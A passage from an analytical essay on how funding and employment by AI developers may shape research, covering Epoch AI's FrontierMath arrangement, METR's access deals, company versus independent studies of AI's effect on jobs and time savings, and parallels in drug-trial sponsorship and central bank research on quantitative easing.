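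OpenAI's score may well be legitimate. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought it was, though he said his team had not yet verified it. The harder problem is that a developer can benefit from a test without training on the answers. If its engineers run the test on 20 versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score, the test gradually becomes part of the development process. OpenAI could do this whenever it liked, but its rivals could not, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

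The 50 reserved problems were a useful fix, but they came late and are too few for a precise check. Besiroglu first wrote as if OpenAI's lack of access to them already protected the results, while Glazer said his team was still developing them. Outsiders therefore could not use them to check the December score when OpenAI announced it. By chance, a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would usually score anywhere from about 13 to 37 percent on 50 problems. The set could expose a model that had memorised the other answers and could solve almost nothing without them, but not one whose advertised score was five points too high.

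### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry money and access before they started work, and to publish agreements on both. It has since largely disclosed its finances. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and most of its paid work, including projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. When choosing partners, it considers whether the results will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence. By April 2026, Our World in Data had noted in its description of the benchmark that OpenAI funded it and that OpenAI's models were among those tested.

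OpenAI continued to pay Epoch AI for work. It paid for harder problems, and in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to unsolved problems. The audit could improve the benchmark for everyone. But the list of paid work gives no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate how much Epoch AI would lose if OpenAI stopped being a customer.

Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. All other donations with published amounts total only about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 95 percent of the itemised total. This funding protects Epoch AI from the AI companies, since it could afford to lose any of them as a client, but leaves it very dependent on one foundation.

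Epoch AI discloses that it also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. It says the gains would give it more to spend if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This is a reasonable hedge for a charity, but it gives an organisation that publishes influential estimates of AI progress a small financial interest in rapid progress.

METR takes no payment from AI developers but depends on them for data. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see private evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the published version, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could still publish its own conclusions, but readers could not see all the evidence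 behind them, and a company that disliked the report could refuse to take part next time.

The free access is a smaller but still significant worry. METR uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so its everyday costs would rise if a company withdrew them. Having five partner companies helps, because a single company that cut METR off would look as if it had something to hide.

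### The economists who moved

Data and pay also explain why economists leave universities for AI companies. The companies hired three professors on leave in 2026. Alexander Imas went to Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek went to Anthropic. Tiku reported that all three had already published research on the economic benefits that highly advanced AI might bring.

They had good reasons to go. An economist at a developer can study usage data that outsiders never see, has far more computing power, and works with the people who decide what the company will build. The pay is better, possibly with stock options. Their universities kept their jobs open, which should also make them harder to intimidate than most in-house researchers, because a tenured professor who resigns over a blocked paper still has a career. Stock options make resigning harder, though, if they lose their value when the holder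 leaves.

The leave arrangement also benefits Anthropic, because a professor who keeps a university title keeps some of the authority of an outside expert. A reader who sees "Stanford" next to a name may not realise that Anthropic now pays that person's salary. Any paper the three write on AI and the economy while on leave should name the company as prominently as the university.

Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organisation on AI and work, expected the new hires to push their employers to release more data, and she praised Anthropic for what it had already shared. But she thought the public would lose something if the new hires could no longer speak freely. She told Tiku that "there isn't an endless bench of experts" who understand the technology and have the public's trust.

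She worries as much about how many experts remain independent as about honesty. Three economists are a tiny fraction of the profession, but few economists have studied advanced AI closely for years. If a Senate committee wants someone to challenge Anthropic's forecast of job losses, Jones and Korinek are among the people best qualified to do it, and they now work for Anthropic. Economists new to the subject can eventually replace them, but probably not before Congress has to make some of its decisions.

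Brad Carson has made the most direct claim that companies restrict the people they hire. He said that companies had hired academics and then blocked their policy papers. He compared this to working for Exxon, which would not let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change. He did not blame the companies, because he did not think telling the truth was their business, but he thought society lost out when papers were blocked.

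Carson declined to name the companies. Anthropic backs the super PAC he chairs, but it is not obvious which way that might bias him, because blocked papers at OpenAI or Google would make Anthropic look better, while blocked papers at Anthropic would embarrass it. Nobody has described what the papers concluded, either. A company might have stopped them because they were damaging, revealed confidential plans or were not very good. The authors were able to show them to Carson, so the companies had not kept the ideas entirely private.

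Stephen Casper worries that the prospect of a company job narrows the research of people who do not work at one. An economist who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a reason to choose a topic that Anthropic will find interesting and to avoid calling for its breakup. The same applies to staff at METR or Epoch AI, who have the skills developers want to hire. A ban on company donations does not remove this incentive, because the money would arrive later, as a salary.

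The prospect of a job could also encourage criticism. A researcher might impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw in its product, as security researchers often do. This works better for technical faults than for policy, because a company has less reason to hire someone whose main finding is that the government should tax it more.

Casper said he vowed never to work for a big technology company because a friend who works on Capitol Hill told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some connection to the industry. This is one person's impression, reported secondhand, but if it is accurate, an economist who turns down such a job gives up some influence in Congress as well as the salary.

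## Company and outside studies of AI and jobs compared

If working for an AI developer affects what economists find, company studies should show less harm to workers than outside studies of the same question. This is hard to test because the two groups seldom study the same question. The companies mostly describe what people do with their products and which jobs those products might change, while outside economists mostly track hiring, employment and pay. Where their questions overlap, the findings don't differ consistently according to who paid for the research.

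### What the companies have published

Much of the companies' research only describes usage. OpenAI's 2025 paper on ChatGPT found that more than 70 percent of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations by task and labels them as automation if Claude substitutes for the person's work or augmentation if it complements that work. The March 2025 release covered only the consumer app, but later releases, including the one from April 2026, added use through Anthropic's developer interface. Neither project measures job losses.

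OpenAI came closer to that question in April 2026. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 US occupations by asking three things about each:

- Can AI do much of the work?
- If AI makes the work cheaper, will customers buy enough more of it to keep as many people employed?
- Does the work still need a person, for legal, personal or physical reasons?

*GPTs are GPTs*, OpenAI's 2023 paper, supplied the answers to the first question, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models generated the answers to the other two. For the question about customers, a model estimated how much purchases would rise within two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. The ratio of these two changes, called the elasticity of demand, largely determines whether the framework predicts that an occupation will grow or shrink.

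Suppose AI lets each worker produce 10 percent more and customers get the whole saving as lower prices. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 (ignoring the minus sign), demand rises by about 15 percent and the occupation needs about 5 percent more workers. If it is 0.5, demand rises by about 5 percent and the occupation needs about 5 percent fewer workers.

Richmond calls the model's estimates rough and says they largely agree with published research, but the agreement is looser than that suggests. A study of Wisconsin teachers found an elasticity of 0.72, while the model gave teachers between 0.3 and 0.45. If the model underestimates elasticities for other occupations by as much, it will predict that some will shrink when they would actually grow. That error would make AI look worse for workers, so it does not suggest bias in OpenAI's favour.

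| Group | Share of US jobs | Work AI could affect | OpenAI's score for actual use | Score as a share of what AI could affect | Rise in unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% | 0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% | 0.3 points |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% | 0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% | 0.6 points |

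OpenAI chose to lead with the 18 percent figure, and that was the one that reached the public. Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk. But Richmond also says that employment may decline in the jobs that will reorganise, such as legal work and accounting. Together, the two groups make up 42 percent of jobs, or more than 60 million people. OpenAI could have led with that figure instead, though Richmond's warning that the groups are not forecasts of job losses applies to it too.

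Kollmeyer also wrote that most of the jobs in that 18 percent were more likely to reorganise or expand than to disappear. Richmond said this of highly exposed jobs in general, but it is least true of the 18 percent. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, whose author disclosed having worked with OpenAI, also praised the framework. OpenAI later applied the method to the European Union and found similar shares, with 14 percent of employment in the group most open to automation and 27 percent in jobs likely to reorganise.

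In Richmond's report, only the last column of the table, drawn from the US government's monthly household survey, measures what has happened to workers. Unemployment rose most in the jobs where OpenAI expected AI to matter least, which is a reason not to blame AI for every weak spot in the labour market. But Richmond grouped unemployed people by their most recent occupation, and graduates who have never had a job have no occupation to record. The comparison therefore presumably leaves out many of the young people among whom other economists have found an effect.

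A March 2026 study by Anthropic's economists found no significant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those insulated from it, according to a summary by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent, a result the economists called only marginally significant.

In September 2026, Anthropic released an interactive tool that lets people test their assumptions about AI and the economy. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes the tool's scenarios. In the mildest, AI slightly raises growth and has little effect on workers. In the most extreme, the economy grows at more than seven times its present pace, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones.

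The extreme scenario is alarming for a company to publish about its own technology, and it concerns long-run effects, which OpenAI reportedly sidelined as a subject. But Anthropic's economists did not say how likely any scenario was, so later events could not prove them wrong. The scenarios can help governments plan, but they are not evidence of whether Claude is causing job losses.

Google's July 2026 conclusion that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them was the most reassuring of the three. Showing that AI was not replacing workers would require evidence of what employers did, and a developer's usage records contain little of it.

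### What usage data can and cannot show

Pamela Mishkin's example of an outsourced worker illustrates the difficulty. The worker might answer emails for an American shop from an office in Manila, using ChatGPT to polish the replies. OpenAI's records would show someone getting help with writing. Meanwhile, the shop might be testing an AI agent, perhaps built on a competitor's model, that could answer the emails without the worker. If the shop cancels the outsourcing contract, the worker's chats stop, and OpenAI can't tell whether the worker was replaced, went on holiday or switched to Claude. The evidence of replacement would be in the shop's contracts and the outsourcing firm's payroll.

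Usage data is the best source on which tasks people bring to AI and how the mix changes from month to month. Linking those tasks to occupations is much harder, as the example of editing documents showed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* measured this difficulty using ChatGPT Business accounts, where people state their department and role when they sign up.

In a random sample of work messages, 61.5 percent concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8 percent concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned tasks from a different occupation. Of the non-generic messages, 44 percent concerned another occupation's work. A researcher who saw only the tasks, not the users' occupations, would count a marketer's coding as programmers' use of AI.

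Richmond's report has this weakness because it relies on consumer chats from the second half of 2025 and does not observe anyone's occupation. Its scores for actual use are also easy to misread. Richmond compared each task's share of work-related ChatGPT use with its share of working time in the US economy, and counted the task as fully in use if the two matched. The scores would be the same if ChatGPT had a tenth as many users making the same mix of requests, so a score of 23.8 percent doesn't mean that people in those jobs use AI for 23.8 percent of their working time.

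According to Richmond, the usage data confirms the sorting, because people use ChatGPT about three times as much in high-risk jobs as in jobs with less immediate change. But AI can also affect about three times as much of the work in high-risk jobs. As a share of the work AI could affect, use is nearly equal, at 26 and 23 percent. Most of the threefold difference in use therefore comes from exposure, which Richmond had already used to form the groups, so the usage data does little to confirm the sorting.

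A different problem is that the labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe a conversation, not its effect on employment. At OpenAI's April 2026 event, Gregor Schubert of UCLA said that AI often works "middle to middle rather than end to end", because people plan the task as well as check the result. A conversation in which Claude writes a whole program may look like automation even if the company hires more people to plan and check such programs, while a tool that only assists may let three people do the work of four.

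### What outside economists found

Outside economists usually have to combine a measure of each occupation's AI exposure or usage with employment records to see whether the exposed occupations did worse. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this common approach. This method can reveal a pattern, but other changes since 2022 may have caused it.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4 percent. They concluded that AI had not caused widespread job losses.

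Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no such gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from slower hiring, since those in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before.

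Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Their own checks give good reasons for caution:

- **Education.** In their main comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to 9.1 points. Further adjustments for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8.0 points, which was not statistically significant.
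- **Earlier trends.** Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.
- **The sample.** The gap is larger in ADP's records, which over-represent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

The education result is the most important because it has two plausible readings. Something other than AI may have hurt the job market for young graduates, or AI may be best at the sort of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

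The study's headline measure also changed. Earlier versions led with declines of 13 and then 16 percent, which were adjusted for shocks to individual firms, but the 19 percent figure is not. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025, so it grew by 4 points rather than the 6 points between 13 and 19.

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, found a similar pattern using different records, administrative data on people starting and leaving jobs. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5 percent in the least exposed. This came to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

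Hiring fell by 28 percent, but the number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Part of the hiring slowdown may come from this drop in departures, because firms have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave. Firms that reported using AI intensively also had roughly the same total employment as other firms. The French data therefore support a slowdown in hiring more firmly than a loss of jobs.

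Other outside studies found no effect on jobs. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported on 14 October 2026 that its measures of AI use had no connection with employment or unemployment, and that the mix of occupations had not clearly changed as AI spread, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, found that in the period up to December 2025, employment grew regardless of occupations' exposure to AI.

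Yale's and Stanford's results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, so even a large change among them barely affects the total. Yale's finding is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but weak evidence about whether firms have stopped hiring junior workers.

Two September 2026 papers on recent US graduates are harder to reconcile:

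- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compared graduates by subject. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among the most exposed, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly household survey and found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Nor was there a significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were outside the usual definition of unemployment added nearly two points to the rate, but did not change the conclusion.

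Both could be right, because a fall among computing graduates might not show up in an average of all graduates, and unemployment figures don't count someone who takes a badly paid job in a shop as unemployed. The household survey may also be too small to detect a modest change in one age group and occupation, which is one reason Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records.

All these studies cover a short period. Daniel Rock of Wharton, another speaker at OpenAI's event, expects firms to spend money reorganising before they see much benefit, as they did with earlier technologies. If he is right, the lack of a broad effect on jobs by 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen by 2030.

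### How much outsiders rely on company data

Several outside studies use figures that AI developers produced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their main exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. They also use the Anthropic Economic Index to examine why young workers' employment fell. It fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude for automation, but not where Claude mostly complemented their work. They call the way this pattern changes with age their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment.

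Anthropic's data therefore helped outsiders support a finding that is unwelcome to companies selling AI. This is a reason to release such data, even though outsiders have to trust Claude's labels. The 19 percent gap depends less on those labels, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern with several other exposure measures.

The same company data can also lead outsiders to nearly opposite conclusions. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo Global Management (unrelated to the AI evaluator Apollo Research), used the Anthropic Economic Index to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in high-exposure occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change in employment, but no comparable change in base pay.

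Both teams used Anthropic's index, so the company's influence can't explain their disagreement. Their methods probably explain more of it, because Edlich and Slok compared whole occupations, which would hide a fall in hiring of the youngest workers.

The Yale lab's first study, written with Brookings in 2025, was also criticized for its company data. It tracked the share of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found it largely steady, as NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman objected that the study's data from OpenAI and Anthropic conflicted and covered only fragments of the economy. He also argued that fixed job categories miss changes in what people do within a job. Friedman is right that a steady average could hide a lot of change, though this doesn't show that the change is harmful.

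Company and outside studies also share a source of error. OpenAI used a language model to rate how much each occupation needs people, the French team used one to rate how well AI could do various tasks, and the Stanford team's main scores came from GPT-4. If language models misrepresent what paralegals do, for example, all three studies could contain similar mistakes.

### Reported time savings and measured task times

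Company and outside evidence conflict most directly on whether AI saves time. In OpenAI's survey, business users reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or about 8 to 12 percent of an eight-hour day. METR timed people instead of relying on their own estimates.

For its first trial, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, so the tasks with AI should on average be no harder than those without it. Over 246 tasks, the programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet they thought it had made them 20 percent faster. Philipp Dubach, who writes a blog on technology and finance, calls this 39-point gap the most important number in the paper.

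METR's trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time, so a survey of such impressions is poor evidence of how many minutes it saves. The trial doesn't show that OpenAI's business users misjudged their time as badly, which would mean AI was slowing them down. METR's programmers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than someone drafting a report on an unfamiliar subject, and they were using the tools of early 2025.

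METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the original programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the results probably understate how much AI helped.

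The study ran into trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

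Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Together the tasks take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45 percent. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, METR would measure no saving.

A survey of a product's users tends to overstate AI's benefits because it misses people who gave up on the product and relies on the impressions of those who stayed. METR's later trial probably understated the benefits because it lost some of the keenest users and the tasks on which AI helped them most. The true effect could easily lie between the two estimates, although it may differ between office workers and programmers.

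Other studies suggest that findings depend more on a study's method than on who funds it. Anthropic's experiment on software developers found no significant time saving, much as METR's second trial did. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees for the central bank. Of these firms, 67 percent used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those said they had already seen productivity gains. This result isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's survey, because a worker can save 40 minutes without the firm producing more.

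METR's free use of AI companies' models doesn't obviously explain its findings either. METR studies whether AI could speed up AI research, so finding a large speed-up would have made its subject look more urgent. Instead it reported a slowdown, and later warned readers not to rely on its newer results.

### Payer, question or method

Published company and outside findings seem to differ mostly because the studies asked different questions and used different methods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Stanford and Yale all found little sign of mass job losses overall. Anthropic's result for young workers points in the same direction as Stanford's, while Fairlie and Wu found no effect. The outside studies disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with the companies. Much of this disagreement comes from whether a study had records by age and whether it counted new hires or the unemployed.

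The funder's influence is easier to see in how OpenAI presented its results, which it could shape without changing any numbers. Richmond's report states its limits openly and proposes early-warning systems for threatened jobs, but it emphasised the 18 percent figure when its own categories could have supported a more worrying headline. The survey of time savings is also the kind of evidence a company would collect to show customers that its product was worth buying.

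The companies' choice of research questions is the hardest part of their work to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic know which businesses buy their products, how much those businesses use them, and when they started. With customers' permission, they could link those records to payrolls and test whether heavy users cut staff or hired fewer junior workers than similar firms did. None of the company studies described here does this. The companies may be protecting customers' privacy, customers may have refused, or the companies may not want the answer, and readers can't tell which from the published research.

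No one can measure how much of the difference between company and outside studies comes from who pays for them, because the two groups nearly always use different data. Company economists use their own companies' logs, while outside researchers use payroll records and public surveys. A fair test would give an in-house team and an independent team the same records and the same question, with both committed in advance to publishing. Even then, the result would apply only to research that the company was willing to open to outsiders.

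## How far employers and funders shift findings in medicine and central banking

The studies of AI and jobs compared above address such different questions that averaging their results would mean little. Medicine has thousands of trials on much the same question, most with disclosed funders. Central banks resemble AI developers in that they employ economists to study the effects of the banks' own policies. In both fields, researchers have counted how much more often findings suit the funder or employer.

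### Drug and device trials

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues carried out the best-known count, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored trials of drugs or medical devices with trials that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The search for papers ended in 2015, so the review doesn't cover more recent trials.

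Each ratio below compares company-sponsored studies with the rest. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common when a company paid.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harm | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
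| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 50 out of 100 independently funded trials favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 out of 100 company-funded trials would. The ratio doesn't mean that the drugs looked 27 percent more effective. The figure for harm is too imprecise to be useful.

Lundh and colleagues found no sign that companies run sloppier trials. Company trials did about as well as others at assigning patients randomly, following them up and reporting the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

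These checks show whether a trial answered its question properly, but a company can also choose a comparison that is likely to favor its product. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A painkiller can beat a placebo in a flawless trial and still work no better than a competitor's cheap pill.

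The checks also apply to one trial at a time, so they can't detect trials that a company never published. But part of the gap may not come from bias, because a company that has already tried a drug on a few patients may pay for a large trial only if it expects the drug to work.

The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to AI companies, although it rests on only six papers. In company-sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the results 17 percent less often than in other studies. OpenAI's emphasis on the 18 percent figure in its jobs report was a milder form of this problem.

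The effect can be much larger in other fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had funded the research. If half of the independent papers were favourable, 80 to 89 percent of the company-funded ones would be.

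None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, all seven would fall in the second group by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the set of studies is small and fairly old, and the wide gap between the figures for nutrition and medicine is a reason not to apply either to AI.

Funders can also affect which questions researchers ask, and these ratios don't measure that effect. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of those projects, 40 percent focused on lack of exercise and 10 percent on highly processed food. Even if every project were sound, the public would still hear more about exercise than about processed food.

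### Central bank economists and bond-buying

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks created money and used it to buy large quantities of bonds, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). It lowers long-term interest rates, which should raise output and prices. Much of the research on whether it worked comes from the central banks themselves.

Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, collected 54 studies of such policies in the United States, Britain and the euro area. The studies had 116 different authors, and about 60 percent of the authors worked mainly for a central bank. Fabo's team recorded each study's main estimate and compared the two groups:

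| Finding | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rise in output, average (median) | 1.75% (1.53%) | 1.00% (1.00%) |
| Peak rise in prices, average (median) | 1.79% (1.17%) | 0.54% (0.40%) |
| Share with a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share with a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

Fabo's team then adjusted for the country and for the number and experience of the authors. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported a peak effect on output that was, on average, 0.72 percentage points larger than in papers written entirely by academics, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap for prices was 1.28 points, with stronger statistical evidence. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts. The differences remained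 when the team looked only at published papers or adjusted for the type of economic model.

Papers by central bankers and outside co-authors usually reported smaller effects than papers by central bankers alone. This suggests that outside co-authors may temper central bankers' optimism, but academics who choose to work with a central bank may also differ from those who don't.

The link with careers is the study's most striking result but also one of its more fragile ones. Fabo's team converted job titles to a six-point scale and looked at how central bank authors' ranks changed after a paper came out. They had 33 cases involving 27 people, with 19 promotions, 4 demotions and 10 moves at the same rank. A one standard deviation larger estimate of QE's peak effect on output was associated with a gain of about 0.6 ranks, or a little over half the step from economist to senior economist.

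Fabo and colleagues found that the link disappeared when they included authors with no recorded job change within five years, and they found no link for estimates of inflation. They also point out that people devoted to their employer might both slant their findings and work harder, and that the harder work could earn them promotion.

The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed quantitative easing. The bank's economists estimated a peak effect on output that was on average 0.88 points lower than academics' estimates, as one would expect if researchers leaned towards their managers' views. However, only two Bundesbank papers covered output.

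Fabo's team also asked heads of research how their banks handle papers, and 24 of the 54 they contacted answered. Managers reviewed every draft at nine of the banks, and the head of research approved every paper at 16. The board was at least sometimes involved in approval at eight. One more bank answered but withdrew after the first version of the study became public.

Eighteen banks said they at least sometimes rejected papers because the results were "not robust or not significant". This could help explain why every central bank paper in the sample found a significant effect on output. A bank that rejects insignificant results will publish mostly papers in which its policy works, even though its managers may believe they are protecting quality. The banks in the survey overlap only modestly with those whose economists wrote the 54 studies, so this is only a possible explanation.

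The difference could also arise without pressure from managers. Economists who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at a central bank, while sceptics stay at universities. Fabo's team had no evidence for or against this. They found no sign that central bankers were more favourable to their own bank's programme than to other banks'. That fits a general belief in the policy better than loyalty to an employer, but the test was weak because few papers covered more than one programme.

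### The criticism and the central banks' response

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023), Weale and Wieladek argued that a few very large estimates drove the gap between central bankers' and academics' findings. They have an interest in the matter, since they wrote one of the 54 studies while working at the Bank of England. When they used methods that give extreme values less weight, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in tone remained.

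Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied in a policy brief, *Fifty shades of QE: Robust evidence*, that the extreme estimates were not mistakes. Many came from respected journals, and Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, relied on one of them in a speech. Central bankers' estimates for output were higher across the whole range, by 0.77 points near the bottom and 1.87 near the top, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. The critics, Weale and Wieladek, say the career result held up when they retested it, while Fabo's team say the critics never checked it.

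Central bank papers probably report larger effects, but 54 studies are too few to show how much larger the typical effect is. Extreme estimates matter to the public even when there are few of them, because officials and newspapers quote them.

A House of Lords committee made a similar criticism in 2021, concluding that central bank research tended to show QE "in a more positive light than the academic literature". The Bank of England replied that, on its reading of the research, QE had affected growth and inflation more than the committee's report suggested (House of Lords Library, 2021). This does not explain why central bankers and academics disagree.

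The Bank of England's *Written Evidence (QEI0015)* to the same committee shows how in-house research reaches lawmakers. The Bank cited three studies on QE's effect on output and inflation, all by its own staff or members of the committee that decides on the purchases. It acknowledged that these effects are hard to measure, but a lawmaker who read only this evidence would not have learned that half of the academic papers in Fabo's sample found no significant effect on output.

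Central banks also deserve some credit, because the European Central Bank published Fabo's study in its own working paper series and employed one of the study's four authors.

### How much readers discount a conflicted paper

A bias would do less harm if readers already allowed for it. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers do, using a randomised survey of economists and a representative sample of the US public. Conflicts of interest, which could be financial, professional or ideological, reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28 percent on average.

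Barrios and colleagues also used a model to estimate that a paper with a conflict of interest is worth 61 percent as much to readers as one without. They checked this estimate against citations in economics, evidence from medicine and simulations with language models. The simulations add the least evidence, because language models probably learned how to respond to conflicts of interest from people like those in the survey.

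The most useful result for AI companies comes from Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, which reports that trust fell by about half when readers learned that the data supplier had the right to review the results. Trust rose by 12 percent when they learned that the supplier had waived that right. If both changes start from the same level, a paper is more than twice as credible with a waiver as with a right of review. Anthropic's written limits on what it could object to in its pilot with outside researchers should therefore have benefited the company as well as the researchers.

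These are survey answers, and people may be less careful when they see a finding in a headline. Trusting every company paper 28 percent less would also be a crude correction, because an in-house economist who fights to publish an awkward result would get no more credit than one who avoids awkward subjects.

### When every paper is accurate

Discounting individual papers does not correct for selective publication. Suppose a company's economists complete 100 sound studies, 50 of which are favourable to the company. The company publishes all 50 favourable studies and 10 of the others. Readers see 60 papers, 83 percent of them favourable, although only 50 percent of the completed studies were.

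A reader who knew the rule could easily correct for it. Each unfavourable paper represents five studies, so the 10 published papers represent 50, and the true favourable share is 50 out of 100, or half. In general, if readers see F favourable and U unfavourable papers, and the company publishes a fraction r of its unfavourable studies, the true favourable share is F ÷ (F + U/r).

The difficulty is that readers don't know r, and the published papers contain no information about it. The same 60 papers fit all of these cases:

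| Unfavourable studies published | Unfavourable studies completed | True favourable share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 83% |
| Half | 20 | 71% |
| One in five | 50 | 50% |
| One in ten | 100 | 33% |

Readers can't tell from published papers alone whether a company publishes everything and has mostly good news, or hides nine out of ten bad results. This hurts honest companies too, because they can't prove their honesty by publishing more good papers.

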